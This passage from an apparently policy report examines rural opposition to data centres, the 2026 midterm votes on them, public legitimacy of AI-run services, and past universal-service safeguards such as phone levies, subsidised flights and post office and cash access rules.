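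Rural areas also face more of the new proposals. White and colleagues cite Pew figures showing that 87% of existing American data centres are in urban areas, while 67% of planned ones are in rural areas. About 39% of the planned centres are in counties that have none today. The same level of opposition will so produce more local fights in rural areas.

#### What people object to

When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in their own words, half mentioned the use of resources, with 18% naming water and 18% energy. About a fifth mentioned the quality of local life, such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned costs, including higher bills. When White and colleagues asked people to rate three specific worries, people rated bills highest. People seem to think of the environment first when they explain their view, but to worry most about a rise in their own bill.

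That worry is reasonable in some states and less so in others. In Virginia, a power company can build plants and lines for data centres and, if the regulator agrees, recover the cost from all its customers. In Illinois, data centres can push up wholesale power prices, which eventually reach households. A developer can pay for the extra capacity itself. If it doesn't, rural households help pay for a service whose users mostly live elsewhere, the reverse of the cross-subsidies that once helped remote places.

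Opponents of data centres include people who rarely campaign together. *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* (Levy, 2026) describes ranchers and farmers joining environmental groups over drought, pollution and shrinking farmland. In New Mexico, an environmental group challenged well permits for a $165 billion complex that Oracle and OpenAI are building, and a Republican candidate from a pecan-farming family raised farmers' fears for their water rights. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that Black environmental organisers had been fighting these projects for years.

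Many opponents of local data centres use AI. In the Annenberg survey, 60% of heavy users opposed a local data centre, compared with 64% of people who had not used AI in the past month. But 29% of heavy users expected AI to harm the country, compared with 54% of non-users. A campaign to make rural people more comfortable with AI would therefore probably do little to win support for a local data centre.

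#### Why some towns want them

Supporters of data centres mostly cite economic benefits. In Gallup's follow-up survey, 55% of them mentioned jobs and 13% mentioned tax revenue. President Trump has told mayors and governors that the jobs and taxes are "enormous". RFD-TV's *AI-Driven Data Center Growth Sparks Debate Across Rural America* reports that some rural communities are optimistic that data centres could support schools and local businesses. Iowa PBS's *Data Center Boom Divides Rural America* describes towns weighing property tax revenue against power costs and the small number of permanent jobs.

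White and colleagues report that the 115 data centres in Illinois employed almost 10,000 people directly in 2024 and brought local governments $127 million, or about 85 jobs and $1.1 million per centre. In a small county, $1.1 million a year could keep a public office or two open if officials chose to spend it that way. These averages are a rough guide, however, because most of the Illinois centres are around Chicago and the new rural ones will be much larger. Tax breaks can also reduce the revenue.

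Whether a town gets a good deal depends partly on who negotiates it. Developers bring specialist lawyers, engineers and financial analysts, while many small towns have a volunteer mayor or part-time officials. White and colleagues suggest that towns check what happened to jobs, revenue and water in places where the same developer has already built.

Compensation would win over some opponents, but it would be expensive. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked people who did not support a local data centre how large a one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% wanted over $1 million. Paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million. At the Illinois average of $1.1 million a year, one data centre would take over 200 years to bring in that much. Answers to a hypothetical offer are unreliable,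 and people may ask for less when a real project is at stake, but the gap between the payments and the revenue is very large.

### Jobs

The jobs most exposed to AI are in quite different places from the planned data centres. Muro and colleagues found that 62 of the 100 US counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election, although most American counties voted Republican. Those 62 hold three-quarters of the population of the 100 and include Manhattan, San Francisco and the counties around Seattle and Minneapolis. The researchers attribute the pattern to where office workers live and warn that it is not evidence that AI has changed any votes. The exposure data also don't measure how worried workers are.

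Workers' own reports suggest that party differences were small until recently. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) used a Gallup panel of American workers and found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently in early 2026. The gap became statistically insignificant after adjusting for education, and after adjusting for occupation and industry as well, Republicans used AI slightly more. Through 2025, the parties were indistinguishable in their fear of losing a job to AI, but by early 2026 a gap of 4.2 percentage points had opened that differences in education and occupation could not explain. Partisan messages may be starting to shape this fear, though a single quarter's gap could also close again.

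#### Robots moved voters right, but AI hiring moved them left

Earlier research found that places and workers hit by industrial robots moved towards the far right and economic nationalism. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for the first years of generative AI. The study compared American counties in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections, measuring AI adoption by the number of job advertisements mentioning AI per unemployed person. Prosperous, left-leaning places might attract AI firms anyway, so the study combined each county's mix of occupations with the jump in AI hiring after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a jump that no county had caused.

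The Democratic share of the vote rose by 3.4 percentage points, relative to other counties, where AI hiring was one standard deviation higher. This relative gain was about five points in Republican-leaning areas and two in Democratic strongholds. Democrats lost ground nationally between the elections studied.

Antoniades and colleagues propose two explanations. One is that moderate voters in places with more hiring thought the economy was doing well and rewarded the party in the White House. The other is that AI jobs attracted educated workers, who lean left. The researchers controlled for robots, import competition and Covid-19. As a check, they also compared the 2016 and 2020 elections, both held before firms had widely adopted AI.

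The contrast with robots is smaller than it looks, because the robot studies mostly concern places where machines displaced workers, while this one concerns places where firms were hiring people to work with AI. It therefore offers little evidence about how a town would vote after AI closed its call centre. The result also depends on who was in power. Democrats held the presidency in 2024, but Republicans have held it since 2025, so voters who reward the incumbent for a local AI boom would now reward Republicans. Only the arrival of educated workers would still help Democrats. An effect of 3.4 points is also surprisingly large for one standard deviation, which is a change of only about 0.1% in the share of vacancies that involve AI.

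People who lose work to AI may not blame AI. Wu (2022), cited by Antoniades and colleagues, found that workers blamed their insecurity on trade and immigration, not machines. A backlash over jobs could therefore be strong in an economically weak region without showing up in any poll about AI.

### Replaced services

Americans as a whole are only mildly pessimistic about AI in government services. In the Annenberg survey, the share expecting AI to make these services less effective was seven points larger than the share expecting it to improve them. Pessimists led by 11 points on education, 46 on jobs and 63 on privacy, while optimists led by 41 on medical research.

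A mild national average can hide strong feelings in particular places, because most people do not depend on a benefits office and asking about effectiveness is different from asking about the loss of a local clerk. Rural Americans also trust AI less in general than other Americans do. The best evidence on differences between places is still European research on the closure of schools and doctors' surgeries, which did not involve AI.

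Services may still be part of the anger about data centres. Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, Texas, said rural voters noticed that the people closing their schools for lack of money were giving billions to data centres. "Data centers felt like kicking rural Texas while they were down," he said in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). This is one campaigner's reading, but it matches the place resentment that Cramer described in Wisconsin. In a survey before the midterms, 28% of voters said politicians who "aren't listening" had affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited the data centres.

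Data centres are also much easier to vote against than the replacement of public services with AI. A developer needs land, permits and often a council vote, and residents can organise at each step. An agency that leaves a clerk's post empty and sends callers to a chatbot may never hold a public hearing. Low opposition at the ballot box to replacing services could therefore mean that people don't mind, or that they haven't had a chance to vote on it.

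### The November 2026 midterms

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centres. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, tracked 47 of them, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46. Ballotpedia, a political encyclopaedia, counted 41 measures, and voters favoured restrictions or opposed development in 40 of them (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). The exception in both tallies was Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of 430 voters rejected an extra review of large industrial projects.

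| Type of measure in Lundry's count | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on tax breaks (Perry, Ohio) | 1 | 87% |
| Advisory question on whether people want data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary halt, or moratorium | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a size or power limit | 14 | 71% |
| General planning rules that do not mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

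Voters supported restrictions most strongly when they had a specific building in mind. In Wilmington, Ohio, the council had rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centres. Residents collected enough signatures to force a vote and overturned the rezoning with about 80% of the vote, even though the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed. Larger places also voted for restrictions, including Alhambra, a city of 80,000 near Los Angeles.

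These places are not typical, because opponents often had to organise to get a measure onto the ballot, and a town that was happy with its data centre had little reason to hold a vote. The results therefore show what happens where opposition is already organised. They are still consistent with national opinion. In the exit poll described in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their community, with majorities in urban, suburban and rural areas.

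The effect on bigger races is harder to judge. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all long held by Republicans. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, compared with 90% for government corruption and 89% for the cost of living.

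The 56% is probably inflated. Lundry describes an experiment in which the polling firm TrueDot.ai randomly split its sample. The firm asked one half directly how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half the figure was 33%. OpenAI paid for the survey and benefits from a low number, but random assignment makes the 24-point difference hard to dismiss. Party loyalty also limited the effect. In the CBS poll, 62% of Republicans opposed a local data centre, but Republicans still mostly voted for Republican candidates.

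### What the backlash has done to policy

So far, the backlash has mainly affected where and when companies can build. In July, New York's governor issued the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind. Goldman Sachs estimates that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned US capacity (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). In Georgia, Democrats also won control of the commission that regulates power companies, for the first time since 1996.

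#### Rules that can slow harmful projects

Conditions on cost and water address the complaints most directly. In Perry, a hyperscale developer must now post a bond before it can get a tax break. Gina Hinojosa, who won the Texas governorship, wants developers to prove that households will not pay more for power or water, and wants to ban the non-disclosure agreements that keep residents from learning about projects. Rules like these would stop projects that rely on passing costs to neighbours but allow those that can cover their own.

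A pause on data centres helps only if officials use the time to distinguish between projects. Texas has a quarter of the planned national buildout, according to CNN figures cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). In August 2026 its governor, Greg Abbott, paused new grid connections for large data centres and ordered an audit of their power and water use. The pause could delay about 300 large centres but left out many other projects, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). In September Abbott also stopped environmental permits.

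Texas had resumed permitting by 16 November, less than two weeks after Abbott lost the election. One of the first approvals was an air permit for a gas plant with 35 turbines to supply a SpaceX data centre. Mesa reports that the grid operator did not plan to publish its audit until 10 December. The pause delayed projects for some weeks without separating harmful ones from the rest. Hinojosa takes office on 19 January and can reissue the pause, but new laws would generally not take effect until September 2027.

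#### Bans that can block useful projects

Bans of any size stop data centres that would have paid their full costs as well as those that would not. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta planned a $1 billion centre, voters approved an outright ban (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). They also recalled the mayor and two commissioners who had supported the project, as Stanciuc reports. They may have judged the deal correctly, and they have a right to prefer quiet to revenue. But by passing a ban, a similar town with a shrinking tax base might give up money that could keep its school open.

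A local ban on data centers has little direct effect on AI services, because a rural clinic can use software that runs in another state. Nor does it reopen a closed office. If enough states restrict data center construction, computing could become scarcer and more expensive everywhere, including for services that fill gaps in remote places. Developers might also move to counties without such rules, where officials are least able to negotiate.

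#### Safety rules mostly untouched

A limit on data centres' power use does not require companies to test their models or report accidents. Public demand for that kind of rule is high, but it did not grow while opposition to data centres was rising. In an Annenberg survey, 68% said the government has done too little to regulate AI. Congress did little in response. In September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) found that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election was a weak one on electricity costs.

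The main dispute over safety rules is between the states and Washington, and it began before the midterms. Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but six months later they were increasingly doing so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). In June, a Democrat and a Republican in the House published a draft law that would override state laws on AI development for three years (known as preemption). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December.

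The new Congress may want stricter rules, but Trump could veto them. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the free-market Cato Institute, sees this as an opening for lighter regulation that both sides could accept. Repealing tax breaks for data centres may be easier. In Texas, 23 state senators from both parties, including the Republican who chairs the finance committee, already back a bill to end the centres' sales tax exemption.

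## When do people accept a service run by AI as legitimate?

Residents of Wilmington, Ohio, could overturn their council's rezoning for data centres because the law let them force a vote. People seldom get a vote when an AI phone agent replaces their benefits clerk, but many may accept the agent if it solves their problem or treats them fairly. Political scientists treat having a say, getting good results and being treated fairly as separate sources of legitimacy. Fritz Scharpf called the first two *input* and *output* legitimacy. *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (Schmidt, 2019) adds *throughput* legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process between people's input and the results, including whether officials are accountable, open and impartial.

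Suppose a county is considering an AI phone line for benefit claims. The line has input legitimacy if residents vote for it, even if some callers end up disliking it. It gains output legitimacy if people get their money a month sooner, even if nobody asked them beforehand. A claimant who is refused may dislike the result but still accept the process if they get a clear reason and a hearing before an official.

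Schmidt argues that good results can make up for people having little say, and that a strong say can make up for poor results. In this account, good procedure cannot make up for the lack of either, but bad procedure damages both. For example, when the European Commission resigned in 1999 over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting, the scandal obscured its achievements. If the same holds for a benefits phone line run by AI, publishing an audit cannot legitimize a system that nobody wanted and that doesn't work.

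### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can leave ("exit") or complain ("voice") when an organisation serves them badly. A city customer of a bank with a poor chatbot can do both.

Suppose a bank replaces the only branch in a town with the same chatbot. Customers could switch to another bank's app, but the nearest branch of any bank is an hour and a half away, so each errand that needs a clerk would take half a day. They can complain, but the bank knows that they have nowhere else to go and that the town brings in little of its profit. If the only provider is a public office, residents can still vote, but a few thousand votes rarely decide who runs a national agency. In practice, remote users of a sole provider have almost no exit and very little voice.

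### The dispute over AI versus no service

The case for AI services starts with people who already lack a service. A news story carried by the health magazine POZ describes MacDonald, a woman in Massachusetts who was running out of blood pressure medicine when the state's largest hospital chain wrote that none of its primary care doctors were taking new in-person patients. The letter linked to an AI-supported programme. MacDonald requested an online appointment with a doctor and spent about ten minutes telling an AI agent why she wanted it.

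Supporters say that refusing such a service keeps people like MacDonald waiting, often on the advice of people who already have a doctor. In an opinion piece published by the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), two doctors and two patients note that only 43% of American adults report a long-term relationship with a primary care clinician. They also want more money and more clinicians, but doubt that these alone will be enough, particularly in the short term.

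Opponents reply that the shortage is a choice, because governments could pay for more staff. Cheap AI makes it easier for governments not to hire them. *The Fundamental Fallacy of "Empathic AI"* (Kreitmair, 2025) describes a company that offers AI "nurses" to phone patients for less than nine dollars an hour. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) warns of two tiers of advice, in which better-off people use AI alongside human advisers while others get only the machine and bear the risk of its mistakes. If people's tier depends on where they live, those in the lower one may reasonably conclude that the government values their town less.

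The claim that refusing AI leaves people worse off depends on what they would have had without it. The claim is strong for MacDonald, partly because the AI agent stood between her and a doctor without replacing the doctor. It would be much weaker if a clinic had closed because the AI had arrived. The claim also assumes that the service works for the people it serves. *AI conversational agents as population health infrastructure* grants that health chatbots are cheap, multilingual and usable where staff are scarce, but warns that they may work less reliably for the neediest, because developers test them mostly in rich, English-speaking settings.

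Over twenty years, the shortage is mostly a choice. American power companies thought farms were not worth connecting until the government decided to lend money to build the lines. A shortage over six months is mostly not a choice, because a state cannot hire doctors who haven't finished training. Knowing who caused the shortage doesn't help a patient who needs pills this week, but a government that has offered AI as a stopgap for ten years can no longer blame the shortage on bad luck.

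Hirschman argued that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries because the customers who would have complained loudest had switched to the lorries. A cheap AI service could reduce the pressure to improve a clinic in the same way, if the most confident patients switch first. But nobody has measured whether governments cut staff budgets faster where AI is available, and many American rural hospitals closed before these tools existed, despite any public pressure to keep them open. The danger is probably greatest where residents are still fighting to keep a staffed service open.

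Kreitmair makes the most fundamental objection to machine-only care. She argues that patients may justly expect *recognition*, meaning that the clinician takes them as a person whose reasons matter. In her view, a chatbot cannot give this because it does not choose to engage, has no consciousness and can make no moral claims on the patient in return. If she is right, improving the chatbot's answers would not help. Many patients do care about something like this. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 93% of people said that being treated as a person was important, though 68% also expected AI to shorten waits. Still, her argument shows only that a consultation with a chatbot lacks something. It does not show that a patient is better off with no consultation, or that a place has been slighted, which would require that people elsewhere still get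 care from a human clinician.

### Would a better AI remove the objection?

Researchers can test this with a *conjoint experiment*, which asks people to choose between two options whose features vary at random and measures how much each feature affects the chance that people choose an option. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt gave 1,919 American job seekers eight such choices between hiring systems (*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, 2026). Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues asked 3,000 American adults to choose between clinic visits in which AI diagnosed a rash (*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

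| Feature | Setting | Rise in chance of being chosen (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | Hiring | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | Hiring | 28.5 |
| Human review after a rejection (appeal) | Hiring | 15.6 |
| Option to have a human from the start | Hiring | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | Hiring | 12.8 |
| Independent check for bias | Hiring | 6.8 |
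| AI better than a specialist, instead of worse than a general practitioner | Rash | 32.5 |
| Clinician present | Rash | 18.4 |
| Approval by the federal drug regulator | Rash | 11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | Rash | 7.8 |

Wang and colleagues found that people valued an appeal as much in a system that wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants as in one that rejects 30%, to within five percentage points. This suggests that people want an appeal for more than correcting mistakes. The value of the human option and the bias check also stayed the same to within that margin. The study could not show this for human involvement, so its value may depend somewhat on accuracy, though people did not value it more as errors rose.

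A more accurate AI can therefore persuade people without removing their objection. Cutting errors by two-thirds won over about as many people as putting a human in charge, which means many applicants would accept an accurate AI over an error-prone human panel, but they would want the right to appeal just as much. However, the lowest error rate that Wang and colleagues tested was 10%, and people might value an appeal less if the system hardly ever erred.

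People may also be less willing to give up a human clinician for better performance when the stakes are higher. Bracic and colleagues found that excellent performance counted for more than a clinician's presence, but their study concerned a rash, which is a minor complaint. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, a study of consent talks before surgery, patients preferred a human doctor with less accurate information to an AI alone with better information. But these patients already had a surgeon, and someone who lives three hours from one might answer differently.

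In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025) asked 802 Australian women to choose between screening programmes, and used their choices to estimate how much sooner results would have to arrive for women to accept AI. Replacing one of the two specialists who read each scan with AI had a preference score of −0.300, and each extra day's wait scored −0.030, so women would accept the replacement if results came 10 days sooner (0.300 ÷ 0.030). They would need results 21 days sooner to accept AI deciding which scans specialists see, and 39 days sooner to accept AI alone. Australian women usually wait about two weeks for results, so no possible speed-up would make the average woman accept AI alone.

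The result might differ where people wait months, but the women chose among waits of two days to two weeks, so applying it to longer waits is guesswork. The average also hides a split between the roughly 40% of women who cared mostly about accuracy and the 42% who were strongly against AI. Pearce and colleagues estimate that ignoring these preferences could cut participation in screening by up to 22%.

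### When the government uses AI

The best experiment on public services is a British one by Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Government*. Its 1,198 participants read about tax, welfare and bail decisions. Some read how officials handle the work now. Others read how AI could do it and what it would improve. The rest read about the same benefits plus one of three drawbacks: the state would come to depend on AI, people could not properly contest its decisions, or nobody could see how it reached them.

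Hearing only about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but also raised people's sense of losing control from 4.14 to about 4.5. Hearing about any of the drawbacks raised that sense to around 5.4 and lowered trust below the level for human officials. Between 66% and 71% of people then wanted less AI in government. Wuttke and colleagues call this "failure by success", because an efficient system may win support early and lose it as people learn what it has displaced.

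That may prove right, but an experiment that lasted minutes cannot show it. Participants also received no comparable warning about human officials, who can be slow, opaque and hard to challenge as well. No version described a system with a working appeal, so the results are better evidence of what alarms people than of what would reassure them.

Other studies suggest that a human role reassures people more reliably than an explanation does. A German experiment by Starke and Lünich (2020), summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), found that people considered AI more legitimate when it supported officials than when it replaced them, and considered fully automated decisions illegitimate. The same review describes a study in which fuller explanations made an automated decision seem fairer but did not make people more willing to use the system again. Wang and colleagues found that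 explanations attracted job seekers, so explanations may help more when people are choosing a system than after it has made a decision about them. None of these experiments varied whether officials had consulted people beforehand, so they cannot show whether having a say makes people more likely to accept an AI service.

Few researchers have compared places. Wewetzer, Goetz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,790 people in northern Germany in late 2023 for *Trust in AI-Supported Screening in General Practice Among Urban and Rural Citizens*. On a six-point scale where lower numbers mean more trust, rural residents gave AI diagnoses 3.63 and residents of the city of Kiel gave them 3.38. The two groups trusted doctors about equally, with rural residents at 1.93 and Kiel residents at 1.99. The gap between doctors and AI was larger for rural residents (1.70 points against 1.39), so by their own ratings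 they would lose more if software replaced the doctor.

The difference is modest, and where people lived did not help predict trust in AI diagnoses once the researchers controlled for general attitudes to AI in medicine. A third of the "rural" respondents lived in Pinneberg, a district on the edge of Hamburg, so the survey provides little evidence about remote places.

### Who gets a say in the rules for AI

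The rules for AI itself raise the same problem on a larger scale. National governments decide which uses need approval, and a few companies decide which languages their models handle well and when to withdraw old versions. A clinic in rural Malawi or Montana has to work with whatever they decide.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between proposals for regulating AI. Proposals that put safety ahead of innovation did better by 12 percentage points. People also leaned slightly towards public over company control, and towards international over national rules. People in Brazil, India and South Africa preferred international rules, as did people in Germany and Britain. Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents favoured national rules, so support for international rules was weakest in the countries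 with the leading AI companies.

Peripheral countries do not necessarily want Europe's rules, though. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology companies to government control. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest this may be because people turn to private alternatives where the state is less equipped to govern complex technology. Well-educated, high-earning professionals also put less weight on safety than other people did. Officials who write the rules mostly belong to that group and could misjudge what everyone else wants.

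Lundgren and Tallberg expect people to comply more readily with rules that match their preferences, though they measured preferences and not compliance. The link is plausible because a regulator depends on nurses reporting false alarms and on small hospitals sharing their records. Staff who think city officials wrote the rules for city hospitals have less reason to do either, so the regulator learns least about the places where the tools are most likely to fail. Rural Americans also trust the federal government less, whoever is president, according to PsyPost's *New study rural Americans trust government less no matter who's president*, so national rules start at a disadvantage with them.

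Rural people do have some political voice. In the United States, for example, the Senate gives thinly populated states far more seats per person than populous ones. But a vote for a senator covers every issue at once, while agencies and companies settle AI contracts between themselves. Utah arranged its prescribing pilot this way before the state's own medical board knew of it.

McNealy (2023), in *We Need A Policy Agenda for Rural AI*, argues that rural communities need "more than mere mentions in frameworks" and calls for participatory consultation. Having rural people propose the rules may help too. Alexander and Shi (2026), in *The Power of Place*, showed 502 rural Americans news items about new state laws, none of them on AI. Support rose by about 3 percentage points when the item described the sponsor as rural and fell by about 5 when it described the sponsor as urban. Respondents were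 31 points more likely to think a rural sponsor's law would mainly help rural areas, though they knew almost nothing about its contents.

That last result calls for caution, because a government could gain trust by putting a rural face on an unchanged plan. A better test of whether residents have a real say is whether they could have changed the decision. They would need to hear about an AI service, and what it will do to the local office, before the agency signs the contract. They would also need the power to refuse the service or set conditions, such as keeping the clerk until the system works for local callers, and to reopen the decision if it doesn't. A hearing after the signing improves only the procedure, which on Schmidt's account cannot replace a say in the decision.

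If every district could veto a national system, one could block a service that its neighbours badly need, or oblige taxpayers elsewhere to fund an office that hardly anyone visits. It therefore makes more sense for districts to control the terms on which a service arrives than whether the country has it at all. Such control is harder to arrange when the supplier is a foreign company that answers to none of the users. The Australian women would have waited 28 days longer for their results if that meant the health department owned the AI rather than an international company that profits from it.

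## Which safeguards have kept remote places served, and which are being tried for AI?

Residents may win the right to set terms for an AI service, such as keeping a clerk until the system works, but someone must pay for those terms and enforce them. Governments have done both for telephones, flights, post offices and cash. (The low-interest loans that built America's electric co-operatives are a less useful guide, because most of the cost of a power line comes upfront, while a staffed office needs funding every year.) Four questions help to compare these arrangements: who pays, what they cost per user, whether service improved or at least held up, and how the protection weakens over time.

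### A levy for phones and broadband

In 1934 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, to make phone and radio service available "so far as possible, to all the people" (Congressional Research Service, *FCC v. Consumers’ Research*, 2025). Since 1996 the FCC has had explicit powers to collect money from telecoms companies for this purpose. It spends the money through the Universal Service Fund, which supports service for rural and low-income customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals (Perry, Tripp and colleagues, *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Universal Service Fund Against Nondelegation Challenge*, 2025).

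The fund exceeds $8 billion, or about $24 a year for each American, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court upholds FCC’s Universal Service Fund authority* (2025). Companies generally pass the charge on to their customers. The law imposes this cross-subsidy on all the companies at once, so competition does not push any of them to drop it.

The fund nearly lost its legal basis. The challengers in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* argued that Congress had given away its power by letting the FCC set the contributions, and that the FCC had then handed part of the job to the private company that runs the fund. A federal appeals court agreed in 2024. On 27 June 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three, holding that "no impermissible transfer of authority has occurred" (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC’s Universal Service Fund*, 2025).

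The ruling doesn't solve the program's funding problem. In *Supreme Court Preserves Federal Universal Service Program* (2025), Davis Wright Tremaine expects attention to turn to reforming the contributions that fund it. Contributions are based on telephone revenue, so the rate has to rise as customers move to internet services that don't contribute.

Value for money is hard to judge from the fund's total, because the fund serves several purposes. Counting new connections would not settle the question either, since people may hardly use them, as with electricity in rural Rwanda. For AI services, the more serious limit is that the fund pays for connections but not for clerks, so a farmer with a subsidised phone line can call the benefits office but may not reach a person.

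### Flights to small towns

In 1978 Congress stopped deciding where airlines flew. Fearing that airlines would abandon small towns, it created Essential Air Service, which pays them to keep flying to places that had flights before then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Essential Air Service (EAS)*. In November 2025 the programme covered 183 communities, 70 of them in Alaska. The money comes from a federal aviation fund and from fees on foreign aircraft that cross American airspace, according to *Commercial Aviation* (Collins, 2026), presented to Congress on behalf of its auditors.

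The programme has slowed the decline in flights but not stopped it. Between 2018 and 2024, daily departures per route fell 5% at small airports with the subsidy and 21% at similar-sized airports without it. The two groups differ in other ways, so the subsidy may not explain the whole gap. But airlines had strong reasons to leave both groups, including a pilot shortage and a shift to larger planes that fly less often.

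Taxpayers paid more for this slightly smaller service, as subsidies for communities outside Alaska and Hawaii rose by 31% after inflation between 2018 and 2023. Regional airlines' costs rose by about a third over the same years, from almost $0.12 to $0.16 per seat-mile, according to GAO's *Commercial Aviation* (2024). Most of the extra money probably covered these higher costs.

The US Department of Transportation's budget request for 2026 would have cut more than $300 million from the programme, according to the counties' association NACo. That is over $1.6 million for each community, which is close to what airlines demand elsewhere. Collins reports that towns outside the programme now have to guarantee an airline $1.5 million to $2 million in revenue for a year of flights, up from $500,000 to $800,000 before the pandemic. Dubuque, Iowa, paid for its guarantee partly with a temporary federal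 grant, and lost its last commercial flights in early 2026 when the money ran out. States that spend their rural health grants on running costs could face the same problem after 2030.

Congress has mostly narrowed the programme by excluding places within a set driving distance of a big airport and by capping subsidies, which keeps the money for places with no good alternative. Some communities disliked what the airlines offered and swapped the standard subsidy for a grant they can spend on charter flights. The grant gives a town some of the control over terms that a county would need when buying an AI service.

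### Distance rules for post offices and cash

Britain protects access to post offices by setting maximum distances. According to *The Value of the Post Office Network* (2025), 99% of the population must be within three miles of a post office and 90% within one mile. In rural areas, 95% of people must be within three miles, and in towns, 95% must be within one mile. Each postcode district is tested separately, so good coverage in one region cannot make up for poor coverage in another. The network must also have at least 11,500 branches.

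The Post Office subsidy is small. In its *Government response* to the consultation on the Post Office, the UK government promised up to £180 million over three years, about £5,200 a year per branch, or 90p per resident. It also promised up to £483 million over two years for modernisation. The subsidy can be low partly because independent postmasters run most branches, often inside shops. But a branch inside a shop may have to close if the shop does. The Guardian counted 70 post offices inside one chain, TG Jones, that had closed or were due to close by early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *The Guardian Reports 70 TG Jones Post Offices Closed* (2026).

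The number of post office branches has held up, at 11,708 in February 2026, but the kind of branch has changed. *Post office branches* (Booth, 2026) reports that 14% of the network in March 2025 were "outreach" branches, which typically open part-time in a village hall or a van. Another 7% handled only prepaid parcels and bill payments. Citizens Advice's *Gaps in the network* found that a third of rural post offices were outreaches. It also counted 1,291 "temporarily closed" branches in 2021, nearly twice as many as in 2017. More than eight in ten of the branches closed in 2021 had been shut for over a year.

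Ministers have responded with a rule that at least half the branches must be full-time and offer the full service. But 79% of branches already met that standard in April 2025, so the Post Office could downgrade roughly 3,400 more and still comply. Such downgrades would most affect the most frequent users, who tend to be older, more rural or less confident online, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Post Offices* (2026).

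#### Cash, and the banking that the law left out

Britain applies similar distances to cash. Since September 2024, banks have had to assess the effect on the area before closing a branch or cash machine, and to fill any significant gap. The goal is free access to cash within one mile for people in towns and three miles in the countryside. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which enforces the rules, has published figures on how many people lived near a free place to deposit cash at the end of 2025.

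| Share of people living within | 1 mile | 3 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Urban UK | 97.2% | 100% |
| Rural UK | 67.1% | 97.3% |
| Rural Northern Ireland | 50.3% | 94.8% |

These figures make rural access look slightly better than it is. The FCA measures distance in a straight line, which can be much shorter than the road around a loch or an estuary, and it counts places where a bank van stops.

Still, over 96% of people live within the government's distances for access to cash, the same share as in 2019, although cash use has halved. These figures come from LINK (2026), the non-profit body that runs the cash machine network and looks for gaps. The law protected cash but not banking, and the share of people living within three miles of a large bank's branch fell from 87% in 2022 to 79.6% in 2025, according to HM Treasury's *Government commits to safeguard face-to-face banking* (2026).

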